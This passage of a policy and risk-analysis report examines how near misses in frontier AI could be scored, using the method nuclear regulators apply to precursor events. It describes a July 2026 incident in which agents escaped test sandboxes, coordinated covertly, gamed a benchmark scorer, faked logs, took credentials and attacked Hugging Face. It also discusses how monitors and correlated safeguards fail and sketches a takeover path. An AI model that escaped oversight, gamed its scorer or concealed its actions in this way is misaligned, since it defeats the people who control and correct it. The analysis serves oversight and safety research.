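The trial is useful for finding weak points in a set of rules, but it can't show how often the rules miss something. The same team designed the questions, chose the incidents and judged the answers. The team did not test the ten incidents against SB 53 or the AI Act in the same way. It is also unclear why the many sexualized deepfakes made with the Grok image generator passed the severity test, which requires level 4, when the paper reports that they did not reach level 4 in any single category of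 harm.

Gomez and colleagues read the laws alongside the trial and identified four design patterns that lead regulators to miss incidents. The one most relevant to near misses is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer can see that its model gave weapons advice or that someone took its weights, but it often can't see what happened afterward. The researchers would require a report before any harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the hazard and its consequences. Public health already works this way, since countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox.

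Reporting rules also tend to treat each incident separately. Grok's users made about 6,700 of the deepfakes an hour at the peak, but no single image would have met a high reporting threshold. EU financial rules, by contrast, require firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. Regulators who never combine small events could miss a pattern like the close encounters near Reagan Airport.

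Some thresholds are also hard to apply. A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether it has infringed a fundamental right. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are clear, but they exclude a breach that does real harm to 10,000 users without reaching either.

The fourth pattern is treating every problem as a separate event with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such a problem doesn't start on a single day, so the researchers propose setting a normal level and requiring a report when the figure rises well above it.

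Reactor regulators use the term "degraded condition" for a period when safety equipment is impaired but no accident follows. If a developer's monitoring of its agents similarly stopped working for three months and no agent misbehaved, neither the state laws nor the EU's definition would clearly require a report. The federal definition of a control near miss might cover the failure, but that guidance is voluntary.

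### Whether near misses should be mandatory

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance think tank GovAI, Zaheed Kara recommends making near-miss reports mandatory. The duty would cover events during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara argues that several jurisdictions already had reporting rules when the recent escapes happened, yet the public learned of the escapes only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and the developers themselves. Even where OpenAI did notify a regulator, EU rules did not require an independent investigation or oblige the company to share the lessons with competitors. He also recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specifying which data developers must keep.

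The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, took a different position in May, before the Hugging Face intrusion became public. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and precursor events. Broad reporting duties could produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones. Vague definitions would lead companies to report different things, making the data hard to compare. Companies would also tell each other less about problems if doing so could trigger a duty to tell the government.

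The NRC's first screening discards most of the event reports that plants file, and its analysts still find precursors among the rest, so the volume of AI reports is less of a concern than it may seem. But AI agents could generate far more events than reactors do, especially if every blocked attempt to leave a test environment counted.

The objection to vague definitions is stronger. One company might see a "foreseeable" risk in an event that another would consider routine, so the differences a regulator found between their reporting rates would mostly reflect their reporting habits. The National Academy of Engineering committee had the same concern about young technologies.

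The Forum is also right that fear can discourage candor, and Kara accepts this by proposing trial protections for companies that report early. But the voluntary channel the Forum describes would not give a regulator much to score. Forum members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share vulnerabilities (including ways around safeguards), threats and dangerous capabilities among themselves, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share this information with governments. It reports concrete safety improvements from the first year but gives no figures, and the Future of Life Institute found that the details of how the agreement works are unclear (*Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025).

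The two positions are closer than they first appear, because the Forum argues that not every near miss belongs in a mandatory system, which leaves room for some. A short mandatory list of specific events, such as stolen weights or an agent reaching the internet from a closed test, would meet the Forum's demand for precise definitions and give a regulator the events most worth scoring. Developers could share the rest voluntarily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, also considers mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels together. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI, though a Forum member, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53.

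Either kind of reporting rule would still miss problems that a developer hasn't noticed or doesn't recognize as reportable. The NRC has its own inspectors to help find unreported problems, but Kara's independent investigators would start work only after someone had reported an event.

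## What an accident model for frontier AI would have to contain

Even complete reports of AI near misses could not be scored without an accident model. An NRC analyst who receives an event report already has one. It specifies the end state, the barriers against it and each barrier's probability of failure, and the plant it describes will be much the same next year. For frontier AI, someone would have to supply all of this first.

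No one appears to have published a proposal to apply the NRC's precursor calculation to frontier AI. The nearest match is *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026), which estimates a humanoid robot's accident risk from combinations of warning signs and puts the chance of an accident at about 80 percent when three different signs occur together. But most of these robot accidents develop within a second or two and have an obvious end state. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework called PRA for AI, which traces paths from an AI system's characteristics to harm in society and sorts the risks into bands. The framework assesses systems but doesn't score past events. Any accident model for scoring AI events therefore has to combine parts that researchers built for other purposes, and whoever builds it has to assume how those parts fit together.

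### Which accident to measure against

Core damage works well as an end state because engineers can tell whether it has happened, and because it comes before most of the harm. A damaged core may not hurt anyone outside the plant if the containment building holds. None of the obvious candidates for an AI end state has both advantages.

One candidate accident is a mass-casualty attack that an AI model helped someone carry out. Such an attack would be hard to miss, although investigators might struggle to establish how much the model contributed. The main difficulty is deciding how much harm an attack must cause to count. California's law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, while *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites an influential definition that starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. The paper asks whether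 a flaw in a model's goals becomes a hazard only once it could do that much damage, and who gets to decide.

The score depends on the death toll chosen as the threshold. Suppose a safeguard bypass leaves a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people, and one in 20 such attacks would kill more than 1,000. The event scores 1×10⁻⁴ with a threshold of 50 deaths and 5×10⁻⁶ with a threshold of 1,000. On the NRC's scale, the first score would make it an important precursor, and the second would put it in the lowest precursor band.

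Another candidate is a major infrastructure failure, such as a blackout across several states. Such a failure is easy to observe, and either a human attacker or an agent acting on its own could cause it. Grid operators also have long experience with their own protections, so an analyst would have better data for the last few barriers than for the first.

The third candidate, lasting loss of control over a model, is the closest analogue to core damage because it is a state of the system before the worst harm. It is also the hardest to define. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares several definitions. The EU's Code of Practice refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition covers only AI systems that operate outside anyone's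 control "with no clear path to regaining control". Some researchers consider loss of control a harm in itself, while others consider it a dangerous state that may or may not lead to harm.

The choice of end state determines which events count as precursors. The entries in this table are illustrative judgments about four harmless events.

| Event | Mass-casualty attack | Infrastructure failure | Lasting loss of control |
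|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets working advice on a nerve agent and does nothing with it | Precursor | No | No |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Precursor | Precursor | Depends on the definition |
| An agent leaves its test environment and an engineer shuts it down | Unlikely | Only if it could have reached control systems | Precursor |
| A developer's monitoring of its internal agents fails for three months | Unlikely | Only if the agents could have reached control systems | Precursor, as a degraded condition |

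Whether the theft counts as loss of control depends on whose control the definition means. The thief can still direct the stolen copy and shut it down, so humans have not lost control of it, but the developer has. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by looking only at one developer's internal use of AI agents. It defines loss of control as the point where people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. An analyst can work with that definition because it includes a time limit. In principle, the developer can measure how long it takes to halt an agent and compare that with how quickly the agent could do damage.

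A regulator could define the end state for the outside world just as specifically, for example as copies of a model running for 30 days on computers that neither the developer nor any government can shut off. The 30-day threshold is arbitrary, as is California's figure of 50 deaths, but with either one, two analysts can agree on whether the end state has been reached.

The model would need several end states, because a single one would leave out too much. European aviation analysts choose from ten types of accident before they score anything, and an AI analyst could give each event a separate score for each end state. Adding those scores together would count some sequences more than once, since a stolen model could lead to both a blackout and a mass-casualty attack in the same sequence.

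Even a list of end states would be incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that current AI risk analysis is limited mainly because analysts cannot list the catastrophes whose probabilities they would estimate. It proposes that some people write detailed accident scenarios while others independently estimate their likelihood and cost, as an insurer would. The 22 experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought many current risk models might give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover so few scenarios. A closeness score would have the same limitation. Although a high score would be a reason to worry, an incident might score low only because the analyst had left out the path by which it could have led to catastrophe.

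### Barriers against misuse and against agents

The barriers depend on whether a person is misusing the model or an agent is acting on its own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts protections into those applied to training data, to the model, to the system around it and to the wider world. The list below, for misuse, roughly follows that order.

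| Barrier against misuse | What could weaken it along with other barriers |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | The data are too large to clean completely |
| Training the model to refuse | A new way of phrasing requests may also get past the filters |
| Filters that check requests and answers | They may have the same blind spots as the model |
| Monitoring accounts and banning users | Staff may see only what the filters flag |
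| The skill, materials and money an attack requires | Good advice from the model reduces the skill required |
| Police and intelligence work | Largely separate from the developer's protections |

For agents, Carlucci and colleagues use public documents to reconstruct the protections at a typical frontier developer. They don't claim that any particular company has all of them. The following list is based on their analysis, with the first and last barriers added.

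| Barrier against an agent | What could weaken it along with other barriers |
|---|---|
| Training the agent to stay within its instructions | A monitor built from a similar model may share its flaws |
| A closed environment with limited network access | The company's policies also set the rules for the next four barriers |
| Human approval for unusual commands | Exceptions accumulate as staff come to trust the agent |
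| Automated monitoring, with people checking some cases | It often runs after the agent has finished |
| Review of the agent's code before use | Reviewers read the agent's own explanation of the code |
| Shutdown and incident response | Staff have to learn of the problem in time |
| The security of outside systems the agent reaches | Largely separate from the developer's protections |

The barriers closest to independent are those that the developer doesn't run. For example, a filter failure doesn't make the police less alert. But even these barriers can depend on the event. If a bypass gives a user expert advice, the analyst can't score the user's lack of expertise as if the user had never received that advice.

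A developer's own barriers depend on each other much more. Carlucci and colleagues describe how all of them could weaken at once without any breaking. Staff grant more exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while agents write more code. Each change is reasonable on its own, but the same pressure for productivity drives them all, so they all reduce protection.

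### How much two barriers are worth

Suppose a model fails to refuse 10 percent of dangerous requests, and a separate filter misses 10 percent of them. The chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter fails, given that the model failed)

If the failures are independent, the filter misses 10 percent of the requests that the model fails to refuse, and both barriers fail 1 percent of the time. If the filter misses half of those requests, both fail 5 percent of the time. If it misses all of them, both fail 10 percent of the time, and the filter adds no protection. Each barrier tested separately fails 10 percent of the time in all three cases, so distinguishing the cases requires testing both barriers together.

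The possible error from assuming independence grows quickly with the number of barriers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten protections that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten. Even a little dependence removes most of the benefit of having ten protections. If only a tenth of each protection's failures come from a flaw that defeats all ten at once, that flaw alone makes them all fail 1 percent of the time, 100 million times the independent figure.

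Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques against seven general ways such techniques could fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share the same weaknesses, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can't provide the conditional probability in the formula.

Experiments on AI models show strong dependence between failures, although on ordinary tasks. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defense program, but replaced the programmers with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. The researchers ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million random test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115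 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Using several programs still reduced failures by about two-thirds. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in the million cases, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed an average of 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once, so an analyst who multiplied the failure rates would have underestimated the groups' failures by a factor of more than 100.

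Buying a monitor from another company may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

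These figures are a good reason not to assume that two models' errors are independent when one checks the other. They are not failure rates for safety barriers, because agreement on a wrong answer shows that the models make the same kind of mistake, not how often a monitor misses what an agent does. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns about the extreme case, in which similar models write software, defend it and test it, and nobody outside the loop checks the result.

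### Where the probabilities would come from

The most detailed published numbers are for cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They followed the six steps in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model estimates the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. The steps of each attack come from a public catalog of attackers' techniques.

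The researchers first estimated the risk without AI from threat reports and past cases. They then asked how the figures would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. For one ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed them and estimated again. An expert who covered the whole scenario had to give about 50 estimates with reasons. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five imaginary experts. A computer simulation then drew repeatedly from the ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

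The AI models of October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but the size of the increase depended heavily on who estimated it. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. A tenfold difference would also move an event by one category on the NRC's scale.

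Most of that disagreement concerned quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, where the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 percent lower than the human experts'. Their estimates of the probability of success at each step were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15 percent. This is mildly encouraging for closeness scores, which depend on the probabilities of the remaining steps but not on the number of attackers. But agreement doesn't make the estimates accurate, and probabilities have less room to differ because they can't exceed 100 percent.

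The attack models have roughly the right form. They multiply the chance of success at each step, given success at the previous one, much as an NRC analyst multiplies the chances that barriers fail. To turn such a model into a closeness score, an analyst would set the probability of each step the attacker had completed to 100 percent and multiply the remaining probabilities. Murray and colleagues did not do this, and they caution that their simplified networks can't answer arbitrary questions about how success in one step changes the chance of success in another. An analyst could score an attack that stopped partway, but not one where the attacker skipped a step or completed steps in an unexpected order.

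*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes larger Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each factor depends on others. These could include defenses as well as attacks, and analysts could update them after each incident. The paper is a call for research, and it leaves open whether to build one large network or several smaller ones. Each added factor also creates more dependencies to estimate, since five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume the factors are independent. They consider this assumption rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others.

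Tests of safeguards are another source. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. A new training method reduced the rate of scheming from more than 10 percent to less than 1 percent. These figures are closer to what an analyst needs than a benchmark score because they measure how well a barrier works. Developers can also run the same test thousands of times, whereas reactor operators can't repeat an accident. If a barrier holds 3,000 times in a row, its failure rate in that test is probably below one in 1,000.

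A test result applies only to the situations in the test. The experts consulted by Jackson and colleagues worried that models can recognize evaluations and that developers may report favorable results more often than failures. They saw existing benchmarks as evidence of what a model can do, but not of how likely it is to do it in practice.

Carlucci and colleagues argue that every stage of the quantitative method fails for loss of control, because there is no established list of steps leading to it, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature. Scores for escaped agents would therefore rest mainly on assumptions for now, unlike scores for misuse, which could rest partly on data.

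A precursor program could itself supply some of the missing evidence. Jackson and colleagues note that analysts can't check AI risk models against past catastrophes because there have been none, and that near misses, which might be used instead, are poorly documented. The NRC's analysts faced a milder version of this problem in 1979 and improved their models as they scored events.

### Barriers that face an opponent, and models that change

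Unlike a diesel generator, a person trying to get past a safeguard looks for ways to make it fail, and an agent trying to finish a task may do the same. If a filter misses 10 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting through at least once. If that person then publishes the method, the filter may miss nearly every attempt that uses it until the developer fixes the problem.

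An agent that one barrier has blocked may try another route, so the chance that the next barrier fails depends on what the agent learned. This undermines the NRC's rule that equipment which worked during an event keeps its ordinary chance of failing. Faked logs like those in the Hugging Face intrusion could mislead both a monitor and an analyst who later used them to score the event. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* cites growing evidence that AI systems can conceal their actions from operators and change their behavior when they detect an evaluation.

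An analyst can handle some of this by changing what the probability refers to. The analyst could estimate the chance that a filter stops a determined user for a month, rather than the chance that it misses one request. The analyst could also assume that an agent will attempt every route it has the skill and access to find. Both choices would raise scores and require judgment.

The numbers also become outdated quickly. The NRC can use years of records because most plants change slowly, but developers replace models within months. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a new model can behave differently from one day to the next while the monitors are still set up for the old one. The barrier's failure rate was then measured on a model that is no longer in use, even though the barrier looks the same on a diagram. Murray and colleagues face the same problem with attackers, whose methods change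 so fast that data more than a year old may be out of date.

The analyst would have to record the versions of the model and its safeguards with each score. If the developer replaced either before the analysis was finished, the analyst would need to estimate separately how close the event came to an accident and how close the same event would come now. The original estimate belongs in the historical record, but the current one matters more to a regulator deciding whether the developer can keep operating.

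### Adapt the reactor method or replace it

Some safety researchers think event trees are the wrong starting point and favor System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. Its users reject the assumption that an accident is a chain of separate failures, because parts that all work as designed can still combine to cause one. An example is ICAO's case of the airliner whose protection system shut down both engines.

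An STPA analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what, including the orders each controller sends and the information it gets back. For each order, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe, for instance because it is missing, wrong or too late, and what could cause that. In Carlucci and colleagues' example, a safety team orders the shutdown of an agent after it has produced harmful output. The team recognizes the danger and the shutdown works, but the company's procedure for approving the shutdown is too slow.

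Carlucci and colleagues rejected event trees because an event tree starts from a clear triggering event, and a gradual loss of control may not have one. They describe agents adding code, tests and documentation to a company's systems for months. Later agents and reviewers judge what is normal by that material, so any consistent error becomes part of the standard without a barrier failing on any particular day.

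Supporters of probabilistic methods can reasonably reply that an event tree can handle the shutdown example by treating a late order as a failure of the shutdown barrier and giving it a probability, as the NRC did for the operators' response to the Robinson fire. PRA also does not require failures to be independent. The NRC already adjusts for common causes, although many AI risk models assume independence. Murray and colleagues add that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

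The reply is weaker for slow changes, because an analyst has to know about a weakness before giving it a probability. STPA is good at finding such weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate how likely an accident was, so it can't produce a closeness score. Carlucci and colleagues left their hazards unranked because they thought estimates based on public information would give a false impression of precision. They also expect different analysts to find different hazards in the same system.

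A system-theoretic method also doesn't automatically handle an AI that works against its controls. One of the methods Carlucci and colleagues used alongside STPA assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Barrett and colleagues' STPA framework excludes the question of whether a model's goals match its designers', and they say it is unknown whether the framework would work for AI systems more capable than people.

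The two sides disagree less than their criticisms suggest. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI, a research organization, co-authored both Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models and Carlucci and colleagues' paper. The methods also serve different purposes. A sensible program would use STPA to find paths to an accident and barriers that depend on the same people, policies or models. It would then draw event trees for the paths whose steps have a clear order and estimate ranges for their probabilities. Misuse fits this approach fairly well because an attacker has to complete certain steps. For gradual loss of control, an analyst might do better to record degraded conditions without scoring them.

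### What existing AI scales measure

Several scales already rate AI incidents or risks, but none of them measures closeness.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, monitors seven signs of possible loss of control, including deception, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. Its warning levels run from 0 to 5. Level 1 means the signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests, level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 means repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, measurable harm, deliberate concealment or several signs in one case. At level 5, people can no longer correct the problem. The levels up to 3 depend on where and how often signs appear, so they are better suited to describing the general situation than a single event.

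MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate individual incidents from news and other public reports. Each incident gets one of five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", in each of 13 categories of harm, and is rated negligible in any category where no harm was reported. Developers' own safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do in tests before any incident has happened.

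In a hypothetical event, an agent under test gets past all but one of the barriers to copying itself to outside computers, and an engineer happens to notice.

| Scale | What it measures | Likely result for this event |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels | How widespread the signs of lost control are | Level 1, or level 4 if the agent hid what it was doing |
| MIT's harm ratings | Harm done | Negligible |
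| Developers' capability thresholds | What a model can do in tests | No change, unless the event revealed a new capability |
| Gomez and colleagues' eight escalation questions | Whether other countries need to know or act | Escalation if it counts as a loss of developer control, otherwise perhaps an alert |
| A closeness score | The chance of the end state, given what had failed | High |

If the first barrier had stopped the agent instead of the last, MIT's rating would be the same.

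## Two AI events scored step by step

The calculations below are illustrative. The dates and facts come from the companies involved, outside investigators and news reports, but every probability and frequency estimate is an assumption.

The first calculation treats the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face as an initiating event. The second scores a degraded condition, a 40-day period before the intrusion when agents at OpenAI could get past a network restriction. A third event, in which an Anthropic model filed visa applications on a live government website, scores low and is included for contrast. All three calculations use the same end state, in which copies of a model run for 30 days on computers that neither the developer nor any government can shut off.

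### How the intrusion unfolded

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing models in *sandboxes*, closed computing environments meant to keep many of its agents off the internet and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent tried to get out on May 8 because its task depended on files it couldn't reach, but it failed. On May 12, another agent left a note on a shared internal server asking other agents for a missing file, and the server gradually became a message board. By May 26, agents had used the same server to reach the internet.

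*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) describes two warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a day after agents gained administrator control of the server, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue.

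The agents' activity overloaded the server on July 4, which was a third warning. The next day, responders found that agents had taken control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. The leaders handling the incident did not know how significant the message board was, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8. Their test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

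METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of the scale. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

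METR found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers. They believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer, although the attack is often described as an attempt to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

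On July 11, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By July 13, they had run code on 41 of the servers and taken full control of at least one. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's messaging platform.

The event caused limited harm. Agents copied some private data into a public dataset, and Hugging Face had to investigate and replace stolen credentials. Agents also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached released software. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

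OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the attack. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* puts the turning point at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, when most of the agents, including the coordinators, stopped at once. METR could not determine why they stopped. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

On July 19, activity on OpenAI's own systems set off the company's alarm. In a separate test, agents running on a different model had found keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. By the end of that day, agents had administrator control of a research cluster and had read 956 stored secrets. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, about a week after the attack ended. The company then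 blocked the test, cut the agents' network access, and on July 25 stopped all use of the model mainly responsible.

### Which barriers remained

As in the NRC's method, a barrier that failed counts as 1. The probabilities in this table are all assumptions.

| Barrier | What happened | Unfavorable assumption | Favorable assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed test environment | Failed | 1 | 1 |
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Not running on these tests | 1 | 1 |
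| Response to earlier warnings | Failed to prevent the attack | 1 | 1 |
| Limits on what the agents pursued | Agents left their tasks, but no known attempt to set up lasting copies | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI's protection of its model weights | No known theft | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Outsiders' ability to find and shut off copies | Not tested | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The first assumed figure is the chance that the agents would have made a serious attempt at lasting copies before their runs ended. Nearly all their effort went into beating the scorer, which suggests a low figure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes agents that refused to take part. But other agents abandoned their own tasks to collect access and credentials for the group. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse in different circumstances, so this figure is close to a pure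 guess.

The second is the chance that such an attempt would get a model's weights out of OpenAI, which depends on how the analyst treats July 19. OpenAI describes the takeover of its research systems as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, and an analyst who accepts that might choose 0.1. But the July 19 agents used keys that the earlier ones had left behind, and an NRC analyst looks for problems that overlap. An analyst who treats the two as one event knows that agents reached administrator level inside the company, and might choose 0.5.

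The third is the chance that the copies would then survive for 30 days. Hugging Face cut off the agents about two days after they first ran commands on its servers, which suggests that an outside company would usually notice. Running a frontier model also takes expensive hardware that somebody has to pay for. But OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done, and agents that had just beaten its security would probably be better than average at hiding.

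Multiplying the three figures gives:

Unfavorable: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10⁻²

Favorable: 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 10⁻⁴

Under these assumptions, the chance of reaching the end state was therefore between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The first and second figures each account for a factor of five in that range, and the third for a factor of four. Even if investigators knew exactly how well OpenAI protected its weights, the range would still be 20-fold.

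Neither calculation gives credit for the moment when most of the agents stopped, because nobody knows what caused it. If OpenAI could show that a time limit ended those runs and that such limits work nine times in ten, an analyst could add a barrier with a failure probability of 0.1, which would lower both scores by a factor of ten. If a crash ended them, that was luck and deserves no credit. Even a time limit would be a weaker barrier than it looks, because agents left messages and keys for later agents to use.

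OpenAI's tests are more relevant to future events than to this one. The company found that its production setup, including the instructions it normally gives its models, can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during this test. That would make such events rarer, but a closeness score assumes the event has happened. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, though the company already knew what it had missed when it improved the monitoring.

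### The intrusion scored as an aviation event

Using the aviation schemes on an AI event requires further assumptions.

Under Event Risk Classification, severity is catastrophic if the most credible accident is lasting loss of control. One analyst might rate the remaining barriers "minimal" because OpenAI didn't know the attack was happening, which gives a score of 502. Another might rate them "limited" because the agents had not obtained any weights, which gives a score of 102.

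A third analyst might object that lasting loss of control was the worst outcome, not the most credible one. A more credible accident might be an attack that spread to several companies and did major damage. With minimal barriers, that scores 101, which differs by one point from the second analyst's score even though the two analysts disagree about both questions.

The score under the European scheme depends on which barrier stopped the event. An analyst could assign the highest severity, X, on the assumption that lasting loss of control could kill more than 100 people.

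| What the analyst thinks stopped the attack | Barriers counted | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face detected it and responded, as a warning system should | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | X3 (yellow) | 1,000 |
| Hugging Face cut off access at the last moment, a late recovery | 1 + 1 = 2 | X1 (red) | 100,000 |
| The agents stopped for unknown reasons, counted as providence | 1 | X1 (red) | 100,000 |

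The last two rows fit the facts better. By the time Hugging Face acted, the agents had taken credentials and code, and most of them had stopped the day before. A warning system working as intended would have triggered an earlier response.

By coincidence, the aviation scheme produces the same hundredfold gap as the probability calculation. Its gap comes from a disagreement about what had already happened, which better records could resolve, whereas much of the gap in the probability calculation comes from uncertainty about what would have happened next.

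### Cotra's "more than 50% of the way"

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, published a much more alarming judgment under her own name. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the incident felt like it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She compared it with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. In the July incident, more than 1,000 agents worked together on long projects to undermine the scoring process and hide what they had done.

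She expanded the passage on August 30 to explain the path she had in mind. Another jump of the same size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, which she expected them to be capable of within about six months. The group could then bring in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed over more work, the agents could gain control of its operations and of future AI development. Governments and militaries might by then depend on the same systems.

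Her figure measures distance along that path, not the probability of disaster. Suppose an event completes six of the ten steps to disaster, which is 60 percent of the way. The chance of disaster is about 66 percent if each of the four remaining steps has a 90 percent chance of happening, but only one in 10,000 if each has a 10 percent chance.

The figure also measures something different from a closeness score. Cotra compared July's agents with those of six months earlier to judge how much further the next generation might go. A closeness score estimates how likely July's agents were to reach the end state that month. An analyst could accept her judgment about the trend and still give the event a score of one in 100 or less, especially as takeover is a far more extreme end state than copies that run for 30 days.

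Her observations are still useful for choosing the first assumed figure. She thought the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but could easily have been sneakier if they had focused on deceiving human investigators instead of the scorer. That suggests their limited aims were a weak protection, because a different test might have given agents with the same abilities a reason to hide from people.

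### Forty days with a broken network barrier

The internet access that agents gained in May was both a safeguard bypass and a degraded condition. Agents could reach the internet by this route from May 26 until responders took the server offline on July 5, but no agent is known to have used it to try to set up lasting copies. The exposure time is unusually easy to estimate because OpenAI's report gives dates for both the first successful use and the repair.

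The score needs two more figures, both assumptions. The first is how often agents at OpenAI would make a serious attempt to set up lasting copies outside the company. Two intrusions like July's each year, each with the unfavorable one-in-ten chance of leading to such an attempt, would give a rate of 0.2 a year.

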